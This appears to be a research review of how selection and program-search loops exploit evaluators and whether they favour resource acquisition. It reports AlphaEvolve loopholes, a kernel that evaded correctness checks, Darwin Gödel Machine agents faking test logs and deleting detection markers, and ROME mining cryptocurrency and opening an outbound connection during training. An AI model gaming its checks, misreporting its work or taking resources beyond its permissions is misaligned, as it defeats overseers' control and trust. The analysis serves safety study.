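| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, where the network was trained, and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two benchmarks the network had not been trained on, choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than using the reward model at all, so these results partly reflect a poor reward model. The method needs no labelled answers, and the penalty takes roughly as much compute as the original scoring. But the penalty's weight needs tuning. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% at *n* = 512, while 0.8 gave 81.0%. The penalty would also miss exploits that look ordinary and reject excellent answers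 if they were unusual.

Huang and colleagues proved that poor coverage limits what any selection method can achieve, and they also designed a pessimistic method that uses random rejection to limit how far the winners drift from the generator. Its performance doesn't fall as *n* grows. They prove that it does as well as any method can in the worst case, while best-of-*n* matches it only under stricter conditions and with a well-chosen *n*. Yu and colleagues object that it is too conservative in practice, because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. The worst-case guarantee is probably worth holding back some good answers when a single exploit could do serious damage, but less so when the worst outcome is a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem.

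### Over-optimization without power-seeking

A selection loop can over-optimize an evaluator even if nothing in the loop has a goal. This happens whenever the loop selects strongly on a score whose errors are large enough among the highest-scoring candidates. The candidates can be fixed texts that take no actions, as they were in all of these experiments.

The same fact limits what we can infer about power from over-optimization. The evaluator's errors determine what the loop over-produces, and those errors can favour almost anything. Selecting with a reward model that overrates length produces long answers, and in the worked example the exploit could be an empty file. Over-optimization would favour outputs that acquire resources only if acquiring them raised the score, or if such outputs tended to score well for some other reason.

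## What have program-search loops exploited in practice?

Programs were passing tests without doing the intended task long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated organisms. One loop was meant to repair a faulty sorting program, but its tests only checked that the output was in order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and its competitors. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication by testing each mutant in a separate environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received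 that environment's inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. Random mutation and selection produced this behavior, which looks like deception.

Unlike random mutation, a language model might understand the test used to score its programs. So when a loop that uses a language model to generate programs returns an exploit, it can be hard to tell whether the model wrote it by accident or worked out how the evaluator assigns scores.

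### Gaps between the sample points

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve, in which the system found loopholes in a problem's set-up instead of genuine solutions. One common source was an evaluator that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative, an evaluator that tests it at 1,000 points will miss a dip below zero between two of them.

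AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluator on the first problem the researchers tried. The task was to find a function that keeps a large overlap with a copy of itself when the copy is shifted by any distance up to 1. The score was the smallest such overlap divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

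A simpler example shows how numerical integration can go wrong. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If a function equals 1 in a strip of width 0.0002 around each point and 0 everywhere else, the evaluator would estimate an area of 1, but the true area is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

Georgiev and colleagues didn't go back to this problem, but they write that if they did, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This would rule out narrow spikes between the sample points, and the same restriction worked well on several related problems.

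The irregular shape of the winning function doesn't show that anyone designed it to cheat, because the best genuine solutions to the related problems were also highly irregular, and one had 50,000 steps. The language model wrote the functions, and the evaluator then scored thousands of simple variations on each. The published account doesn't establish whether the model used knowledge of this weakness in numerical integration or the loop just kept whichever functions scored highest.

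### A score better than the best possible

Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given share of all possible connections. Mathematicians know the exact curve. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 lists of numbers, each defining a network. The evaluator plotted each network's share of connections against its share of triangles, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better.

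The mistake was joining the points with straight lines. A large network with half of all possible connections can avoid triangles almost entirely, but one with two thirds must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, a straight line puts the minimum at 11.1%. The true minimum is about 11.9%, so the line includes combinations of connections and triangles that no large network can have.

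AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of this area as possible. Every network it returned was genuine, but the score was better than the true optimum. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because they knew the exact curve.

They fixed the evaluator using two facts about the minimum share of triangles. It never falls as connections are added, and never rises more than three times as fast as the share of connections. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and counted only the area below all the lines. In the example, this gives 22.2% at the halfway point, which is much too high, but the error can no longer make a solution look better than it is. Adding points in between lowers the estimate, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

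Blind search seems the most likely explanation, because the researchers had told AlphaEvolve only that it needed to find lists of numbers. But the model may have recognized the problem. In a separate experiment, they asked AlphaEvolve to maximize a hidden function related to number theory, and it identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field, as important.

### A language model that gave away the answer

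Some evaluators contain language models, which can have weaknesses too. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve programs to play a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function it identified. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 units to question an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function. For another 10 units, it could consult a second model that hadn't. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

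At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. They then gave the answers and some sample values to the second model and asked it to write code to find the function. Testing one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model for the oracle and told it never to reveal the function. But when a program phrased its question in a certain way, the oracle sometimes repeated the function's formula in its reply. By the end, the search was selecting among the best programs by how quickly they got the oracle to do this.

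The researchers then allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no", and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers. The resulting programs did better than ones that couldn't consult language models, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

Understanding is harder to rule out in this case. A language model generated the questions, and a capable one could guess that a weaker model would reveal the answer. But an ordinary question could also have produced a leak by accident, and the program containing it would then have scored well and left more descendants. To tell which happened, we would need to see the reasoning behind the first successful question, or how often the generator wrote similar ones before any had worked.

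### Closing loopholes in advance

Georgiev and colleagues also designed some evaluators to prevent exploits they expected. One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every corner has at least four other corners at the same distance from it. A program could nearly satisfy this condition by bunching corners together, because bunched corners are all at nearly the same distance from any corner far away. The evaluator therefore scaled the polygon to a width of 1 and divided the error by the square of its shortest side. If the shortest side is one millionth, this multiplies the error by a trillion.

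Another problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch each other. Nearly parallel cylinders may meet only at a great distance, where rounding errors could make a near miss look like contact. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

Better checks usually take more computing time. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. In a problem about polynomials, they used a coarse set of sample points during the search and checked the finished solutions on a finer set. This takes less computing time than using the finer set throughout, but the researchers only learn that a winning solution is bad after the loop has spent its time on it.

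The mathematician Gergely Bérczi had similar problems as an outside user of AlphaEvolve. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes about ten experiments on each of three problems, lasting from a few hours to two days. Running several short experiments was essential, partly because it let Bérczi close "unintended loopholes" between them. Automatic summaries of each run, which could involve more than 5,000 candidates, helped identify mistakes. Bérczi also warns that the search tends to stall or exploit the evaluator if the scoring rule gives no credit for partial progress.

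As one precaution, Bérczi relabelled each test case at random several times and kept the program's worst score. In a network problem, for example, the names of the points shouldn't matter. A program that relies on the names and succeeds on nine relabellings out of ten would have an average score of 0.9 but a worst score of 0. Using the worst score discourages overfitting, which is a different failure from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

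### Overfitting the tests

An overfitted program really does well on the cases used to select it but does worse on others, so new cases of the same kind will reveal the problem. They may not reveal an exploit, because the evaluator makes the same mistake on them. For example, the program that returns an empty list would pass the sorting test on any new list.

AlphaEvolve produced a program that worked reliably only on the cases it was scored on. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 36. The winning program's scores were accurate, since it did use the fewest possible tiles for those sizes (45 for size 36),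 but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured overfitting in some of the 121 runs in their dataset, EvoTrace, which covers four search frameworks and 16 tasks. Ten of these tasks came from programming contests, where a public set of tests guided the search and a private set determined the real result. For 30 combinations of framework and contest problem, they rescored the programs on the private tests. The table compares each run's starting program with its final one.

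| Framework | Problems scored | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change | Largest fall in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1,610 |

In nine of the 30 cases, the public score improved while the private score got worse. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, but their counts show that three did. EvoX overfitted on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6.

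These percentages don't show how much the falls varied in size. Five of the nine were smaller than 50 rating points, including two of 1 and 3 points that may be noise, but three were large. On one problem, ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen, so both runs would have looked successful from the public scores alone.

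Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicts overfitting better than the choice of framework. On ahc027, for example, three of the four frameworks overfitted. The evidence is thin, because 30 results across ten problems and four frameworks leave very few for each combination. The private scores also don't show why a program got worse. It may have fitted its settings to the public cases or relied on some quirk of the public tests, and we would have to read the program to know which.

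The edits in these runs suggest one way overfitting could happen. The most common edit changed a numerical setting, such as how quickly a search lowers its chance of accepting worse solutions. On mathematical tasks, this tuning accounted for much of the late progress. The researchers took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard tuning method with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the entire run. A higher score is a real improvement if it measures exactly what the designers want, but in a programming contest, tuning can fit a program to the particular cases in the public tests.

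### GPU kernels and agents that edit themselves

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, the programs that run on graphics processors. The evaluator checked each kernel's output against a reference program and measured its speed. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on some tasks. Outside users who ran the code soon found that one of the publicized kernels was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It revised its evaluator and its claims.

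One explanation from outside users was that a kernel could pick up the reference program's answer from memory that the evaluator had reused. If so, a kernel that failed to write its own output, an ordinary programming mistake, could pass and would run very fast because it skipped the work. Selection would favour that mistake even if the model had never considered the evaluator, so the exploit is weak evidence that the model understood it.

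The evidence is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and an archive keeps the resulting versions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues report that agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and produced fake logs. The researchers tried to evolve agents that did this less often, using markers in the logs to detect false claims about tool use. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers discovered this by examining the changes to the agent's code.

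Removing exactly the markers that the evaluator needs looks much less like chance than leaving a kernel unfinished. The model that wrote the change had also received an instruction that drew attention to those markers. The claim that no agent intended the exploit is therefore harder to defend here than in the other cases. But a model could also delete logging code while tidying a program, and a single successful edit isn't enough to show why the model made it.

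Agents that learn from their own experience can also become less safe without exploiting an evaluator. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues studied agents that change their models, memories, tools or workflows. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools. In one example, a customer-service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please customers and starts offering refunds nobody asked for.

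The refund example resembles over-optimization, because customer ratings are a poor proxy for what the company wants. But the agent also reads its memories and chooses what to do, so this isn't selection among goalless outputs. Other safety losses may have a simpler cause. If a process rewards task success and never measures whether the agent still refuses dangerous requests, it doesn't reward the agent for continuing to refuse them.

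### How often does this happen?

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues collected striking anecdotes, which leave out the runs in which nothing strange happened. Georgiev and colleagues report on 67 problems, including many on which AlphaEvolve found nothing new, but they don't say how many runs produced an exploit. Researchers also often fix an evaluator and rerun the search, and they may never publish the first attempt.

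Some exploits are also much easier to notice than others. The triangle problem had a known optimum, so any score that beat it had to be wrong. On an open problem, an exploit that raised the score by 2% could look like a new record. The known cases therefore probably include too few exploits that produced plausible scores.

EvoTrace could help estimate how often program-search loops exploit their evaluators, because it contains the full code and scores of more than 10,000 programs, including the failures. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types, such as bug fixes and changes to numerical settings, but had no type for exploiting the evaluator. They found overfitting in nine of 30 cases on one set of contest problems, but we can't use that as a rate of exploits.

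The same researchers developed a method that could help explain where exploits come from. They took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically achieved about 76% of the original score. Someone could repeat this test using a prompt that led to an exploit, with and without the description of the evaluator. If the exploit appeared in six of ten replies with the description and in none without it, the model would probably be using what it knew about the evaluator. If it appeared once in several hundred replies either way, chance and selection would be enough to explain it.

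## Can a loop favour resource-acquiring outputs that nothing in it wants?

Most exploits that program-search loops have found only raised a score. But suppose a loop gives each candidate program ten minutes to process as many images as it can, and one program begins by renting a second computer. That program will probably process more images than the others, so the loop will keep it, even if neither the program nor the loop has a goal.

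A loop will favour candidates for the resources they acquire if four conditions hold:

1. Some candidates acquire resources when someone runs them or follows them.
2. The generator can produce those candidates.
3. The resources raise the score before scoring ends.
4. The evaluator does not charge for the resources, or charges less than they add.

Suppose one computer processes 10 images a minute, so an ordinary program scores 100 in a ten-minute test. The renting program spends the first two minutes arranging the second computer, then processes 20 images a minute for eight minutes and scores 160. In a three-minute test it would lose 20 to 30, and in a four-minute test the two programs would tie. If the evaluator deducted 5 images for each minute the extra computer was used, the renting program would still win the ten-minute test 120 to 100. The ordinary program would win only if the deduction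 exceeded 7.5 images a minute.

Whether the loop returns a program that rents a computer depends as much on how often the generator proposes one as on the price of renting. If one proposal in 100,000 rents a computer, best-of-100 will return such a program at most about 0.1% of the time. Evolution may not help, because logging in to a rental service doesn't raise the score until the program also starts a machine and sends it work. These conditions concern the one scoring rule that the designers wrote, while retargetability concerns how many possible rules would favour renting.

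Resource acquisition can also spread when it does nothing to improve the score. If the fastest program in a run happens to open an unnecessary online account, a loop that selects for speed will keep the account-opening code along with the rest of the program.

### Three candidates

| Condition | Matrix-multiplication routine | Business plan | Program with network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or following it acquires resources | No | Yes | Yes, if it rents machines |
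| The generator can produce such a candidate | No such candidate exists | Yes | Depends on the generator |
| The resources raise the score in time | No | No, but a forecast of them can | Yes, in a long enough test |
| The evaluator does not charge for them | Irrelevant | Depends on the scoring rule | Only if the designers leave out the bill |

AlphaEvolve's rule for matrix multiplication only picks a tile size. Some sizes use more of the chip's memory, but that memory is free again once the multiplication ends. No tile size acquires resources, so stronger selection can only produce a faster routine.

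In the business plan example, one language model might write 1,000 plans and another might score the texts. Following the winning plan might bring in capital, staff and customers, but those resources can't have raised its score, because the loop picked the plan before anyone had followed it. But if the second model scores plans by predicted profit, it will give high scores to plans that it predicts will bring in a lot of capital. The prediction then affects selection in the same way as the resources would have.

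The program with network access can meet all four conditions. Its designers can prevent this by cutting off the network or by lowering the program's score for every minute it uses on any machine. Measuring machine use isn't enough if the score leaves it out, as RankEvolve's score does with running time.

### Using, keeping and controlling

"Acquiring resources" can mean at least three things. A program may use extra memory or processor time during a task and release it at the end. It may acquire something that outlasts the task, such as money or a machine that keeps running. Or it may gain power over people, so that they depend on it or do what it leads them to do.

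The image test rewards only the use of a second computer, but it can accidentally favour keeping one. Suppose one program takes six seconds to shut down its rented machine before the ten minutes end, and so processes 158 images. Another program leaves its machine running, processes 160 and wins. That machine keeps running after the test, although nothing in the program represents it as worth keeping.

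A candidate can gain power over people only if people respond to what it does. Nobody responds to the candidates in the image test, but customers do in a loop that selects advertisements by how many customers they attract.

### Does the danger lie in the plan?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even an AI built as a tool instead of an agent could return dangerous plans if its search for them was powerful. Yudkowsky took a similar view in a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo. He described hard problems as searches for an output whose results score highly. In reply to one proposal, he said that systems able to do powerful research would be dangerous because of the work they did. In a dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that makes decisions.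 The dialogue applies this to an oracle that only outputs plans.

Suppose a delivery company uses a loop that scores plans by the predicted share of parcels that arrive on time. One plan is to buy $5 million worth of vans, with a predicted share of 94%. Another is to buy every depot in the city for a total of $100 million, with a predicted share of 98%. The loop returns the second plan, which would also shut out every other delivery company, although nobody asked for that and it isn't a goal of the loop.

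The company could deduct one point for every $10 million spent. The vans would then score 93.5 and the depots 88. But a third plan might get the depots for almost nothing by threatening their owners, and a penalty based on spending would barely lower its score. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, because the designers would have to think of every kind of harm a winning plan might involve and deduct enough points for each.

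The argument is weaker if it assumes that the loop can find the plan. A search over all possible plans would include the threats, but a loop that draws 100 plans from a language model might not. This protection shrinks as the search gets stronger or the model gets better at planning.

It also matters what the plan is about. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible, and said that an outer framework would have to direct the search for proofs, but that the framework might be powerful enough without making the mathematician an agent. A formal proof fails the condition about acquiring resources, as a tile size does, because a proof checker scores only whether each step is valid. Yudkowsky was more worried about science, because it involves forming hypotheses about the real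 world and planning experiments.

The argument shows that a search can return a dangerous plan even if the searcher wants nothing, but not that powerful searches generally do. That depends on whether the plans affect the world and on what the evaluator leaves out.

### Do resource limits squeeze it out?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects optimization to have nearly the opposite effect. He imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services. A short definition on the online forum LessWrong describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This contrasts with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

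Drexler argues that competing systems have to keep down their size, training time and running costs. Anything that adds to these without helping with the task makes a system less competitive, so optimization tends to remove it, and stronger optimization removes more. He writes that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination." He accepts that a system may perform tasks its developers don't know about, but says these won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to external objectives.

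So the loop could still favour two of the programs in the image test. One rents a second computer, which is costly but helps with the task. The other leaves the computer on after the test, which doesn't help with the task but costs the program nothing. Resource limits remove the first behaviour only if the evaluator charges enough for the computer, and the second only if the evaluator also charges for time after the test.

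Developers have good reason to count the computing time they pay for, but less reason to count costs that fall on other people, such as the owner of a server that a program uses without permission. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing about waste within a company than about resources a candidate can take from outsiders for free.

He also expects systems to lack abilities far from their task, so a vision system won't be able to prove theorems. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a reason to doubt this for more closely related tasks. Training a system to drive red cars also produces most of what it needs to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wants that. Similarly, a language model that can write ordinary network code can probably write code that rents a server. Resource limits won't remove this ability if it shares most of its machinery with a useful one.

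Drexler agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky on more than this contrast suggests. He writes that convergent instrumental goals naturally arise as tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, as well as intended services, but that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a will. A loop that keeps selecting programs that rent computers would produce something like a tropism. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the tasks people will set. Drexler's argument holds if a task has a clear end and the evaluator penalizes candidates for all the resources they use. But if the task is to produce a plan to change the world and the evaluator scores only the result, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right to worry.

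### Programs that compete for memory

Digital replicators, programs that copy themselves, provide the clearest evidence that goalless programs can spread by taking resources. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote a self-replicating program for a virtual machine called Tierra and let its copies mutate and compete for memory and processor time. The programs diversified, and some came to live as parasites on others or in symbiosis with them.

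Such competition can be so effective because an advantage in copying speed compounds. Suppose a program of 80 instructions copies one instruction per step, and every copy then starts copying itself. After 800 steps there are 1,024 copies. A variant with only 40 instructions, perhaps because it uses a neighbour's copying code, would have about a million copies by then if there were room for them. The variant would fill most of the memory without representing memory, copies or neighbours.

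Ray supplied the first replicator, but later experiments started without one. *Computational Life* (2024) reports that self-replicators tended to arise when random, non-replicating programs modified themselves and each other, with or without background mutation. The environment had no explicit measure of fitness. After replicators appeared, increasingly complex dynamics emerged.

Interaction may not be necessary for replicators to appear. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, the computer scientist Koza found that random search could produce self-replicating programs in the programming language Lisp, and that genetic programming could then evolve them further. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up to *Computational Life*, credits a colleague in its acknowledgements with raising the issue that randomness finds self-replicators quickly. If random search can find replicators in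 a programming language, a generator working in that language doesn't need to be sophisticated to meet the condition that it can produce such candidates.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) places Tierra in a line of research that runs from von Neumann through Avida, another system of evolving programs, to modern work. It also compares the replicators in *Computational Life* with Barricelli's self-replicating number patterns, which arose from local rules without anyone designing them.

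The design of systems like Tierra nearly guarantees all four conditions. A program spreads by copying itself into memory, so taking memory is the same as succeeding. In an outer loop such as AlphaEvolve, the loop copies the programs. A program has more descendants if it scores well, and it can't gain more by occupying more memory. Replicators are therefore strong evidence that programs can acquire resources without wanting them, but weak evidence that ordinary program search will favour resource acquisition. The replicators' copies outlast the programs that made them, but only inside a virtual machine, where they have no power over anyone.

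### Models trained to win an audience

Sales, votes and attention are resources too, and people already select messages by how well they attract them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that attract these resources. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

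For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 simulated people with different biographies. In the simpler method, El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model on the other one, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. This amounts to repeated best-of-two selection in which training carries each result forward. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages.

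GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows results for text feedback, including the trained model's win rate against its untrained version.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
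| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both methods, harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated audience judged only the competing messages, so a false claim was a disadvantage only if it put people off.

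The largest increase, 188.6%, is relative to a low baseline: Qwen's rise in the table is from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also combines results from different runs. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with the simpler method. In that Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%.

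The study doesn't show that falsehoods caused the wins. Llama attracted more attention on social media while its disinformation fell by 28.9%. With the simpler method, Qwen misrepresented products 57.1% more often, yet its win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a point. Comparing the win rates of true and false messages about the same product would test this more directly.

The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred product descriptions from Llama trained with text feedback to those from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the trained model's win rate with simulated customers.

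Of this evidence, the experiment comes closest to power over people, since winning votes and customers means influencing what people do. Drexler's report contains a similar, earlier warning that competitive pressures may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages." But the voters were simulated, and in real use the votes would go to a candidate and the money to a seller, not to the model. The models also reasoned before writing each message, so some aim of winning people over may have been present in the generator.

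### Unrequested mining during training

The most direct report of an AI system taking resources during training comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of ROME, a 30-billion-parameter language model that does programming tasks. The team, which has links to Alibaba, trained ROME by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks chosen for their moderate difficulty. The model received a positive reward only if its work passed all the tests for a task.

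Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged the problem when it detected traffic from the training servers that looked like attempts to reach the internal network and mine cryptocurrency. The team initially suspected an outside attack or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred across several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the relevant actions.

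In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely despite protections against incoming connections. The team also observed it using graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the report, no prompt asked for either action, and neither was necessary for the tasks.

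ROME meets most of the four conditions. Mining acquires resources, the model could evidently produce the commands, and tests of a program's correctness don't penalise diverting processors. But mined coins don't help a program pass its tests, so the resources apparently didn't raise the score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that the model mined to get a higher reward. The developers' account doesn't support this. They call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but don't identify any goal that mining would have served.

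Mining could instead have been a by-product. The training method in *Let It Flow* gives every step of a successful episode a share of the reward, with smaller shares for steps further from the end. If the share falls by 10% per step, a mining command five steps before the end receives 0.9⁵, about 59%, of the reward. On average this doesn't favour a useless command, because anything else the model might have done at that step would receive just as much. But if successful episodes are rare, a few that happen to include the command could make it more common for a while. This explanation assumes that the runs with the alerts used the same method.

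The commands could also have come from the model's earlier training. Live Science notes that the trigger is unclear, and that the training data might have included automated mining. To distinguish these explanations, the developers could count mining commands before and after reinforcement learning, and in successful and failed episodes. If mining became more common and appeared mainly in successful episodes, selection would be the more likely cause. If it was just as common beforehand, reinforcement learning would explain little of it.

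The published account of the incident doesn't report how many episodes involved mining, whether the model obtained any coins, or who would have received them. The evidence also comes only from the developers. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment when Axios covered the story in March in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

If the account is accurate, ROME used resources beyond what its tasks required. Coins and an outside connection could have outlasted an episode, but the report doesn't establish that either did. The developers warn that such a connection could weaken people's control over the system, though they don't report that the model used it that way. In response, they tightened restrictions and added training examples in which the model completes similar tasks safely.

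## Does scoring each candidate on a short episode rule out long-horizon resource acquisition?

Suppose a loop scores programs on a ten-minute test, and one program opens an investment account that will be worth $1,000 next month. The loop selects the winners before the money arrives, so the money can't help the program win. This suggests that short episodes are a simple safeguard. If designers shorten the stretch of behaviour that the loop scores, called an episode, the loop shouldn't favour candidates for acquiring resources that only become useful later.

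An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes this argument precise. Let *z* measure some trait of a candidate, *w* the number of copies the loop makes of it, and *δ* the average difference in the trait between those copies and the original. A bar over a letter means the population average. In one round, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E[*wδ*]/w̄.

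The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait get more copies. The second term covers changes that happen during copying, such as edits to a program.

Suppose *z* is 1 for programs that open the account and 0 for the rest. If opening it makes no difference to the score, the expected covariance is zero, whether the account will be worth $1,000 or $1 million. The equation has no term for a later payoff, so the payoff doesn't directly affect which programs are selected.

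### Traits that spread without a reward

Selection doesn't push programs towards or away from opening the account. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and the behaviour may still occur incidentally.

The trait can spread by chance. If one program in a population of 20 opens the account, and all 20 always score the same, random copying gives that program a 5% chance of eventually becoming the ancestor of the whole population. The generator can also keep adding the trait, an effect represented by the second term in Price's equation. If 1% of edits add code that opens an account and no edit ever removes it, about 63% of programs will contain that code after 100 rounds of editing.

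A trait can also spread as a by-product of something that does raise the score. In the image-processing test, a program that left its rented computer running scored 160, while one that shut it down scored 158. Suppose half the population leaves the computer running, and the loop makes copies in proportion to score. The covariance between leaving it running and score is 0.5, and the average score is 159, so the share that leaves it running rises by 0.5/159, from 50% to 50.3%. After 175 rounds it reaches 90%, and a loop that kept only the top scorer would reach 100% in one round. Shortening the test wouldn't help, because the six seconds saved by skipping the shutdown matter even more in a shorter test.

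### A program that invests

A later payoff can affect selection if the loop scores it before selecting. Suppose a plain program scores 1.0 in every episode. An investing program uses a tenth of each episode to maintain an index on disk, which lowers its score by 0.1. From the second episode on, the index it has already built raises its score by 0.2. It therefore scores 0.9 in the first episode and 1.1 in each later one.

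| Who can use the index | Program | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its builder | Investing | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Only its builder | Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Every program | Investing | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Every program | Plain | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

If only the investing program can use its index, a loop that selects on total score favours the plain program after one episode. The two programs tie at 2.0 after two episodes, and the loop favours the investing program after three. If every program can use the index, the plain program gets the same benefit without giving up any score in the first episode. It scores 1.2 from the second episode on, so its total is higher however many episodes the loop counts.

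The result also depends on how the loop combines scores. If it ran two episodes but scored only the second, the private investor would win 1.1 to 1.0, because its loss in the first would not count.

Even a loop that selects after every episode can favour investing if selection is weak enough. Suppose the loop copies programs in proportion to their latest score, and each copy inherits its parent's private index. If the two programs start equally common, investors fall to 47.4% of the population after the first episode, then rise to 49.7% after the second and 52.1% after the third. A loop that discarded the lower scorer each time would have eliminated them after the first episode. So a short episode prevents investment only if selection removes investors before they benefit, or if nothing they build survives.

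### Myopic learners inside an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop can undo a design meant to ignore later payoffs. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate by predicting their readers better or by changing their readers so that they become easier to predict. They call this change in readers auto-induced distributional shift, because the system changes the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

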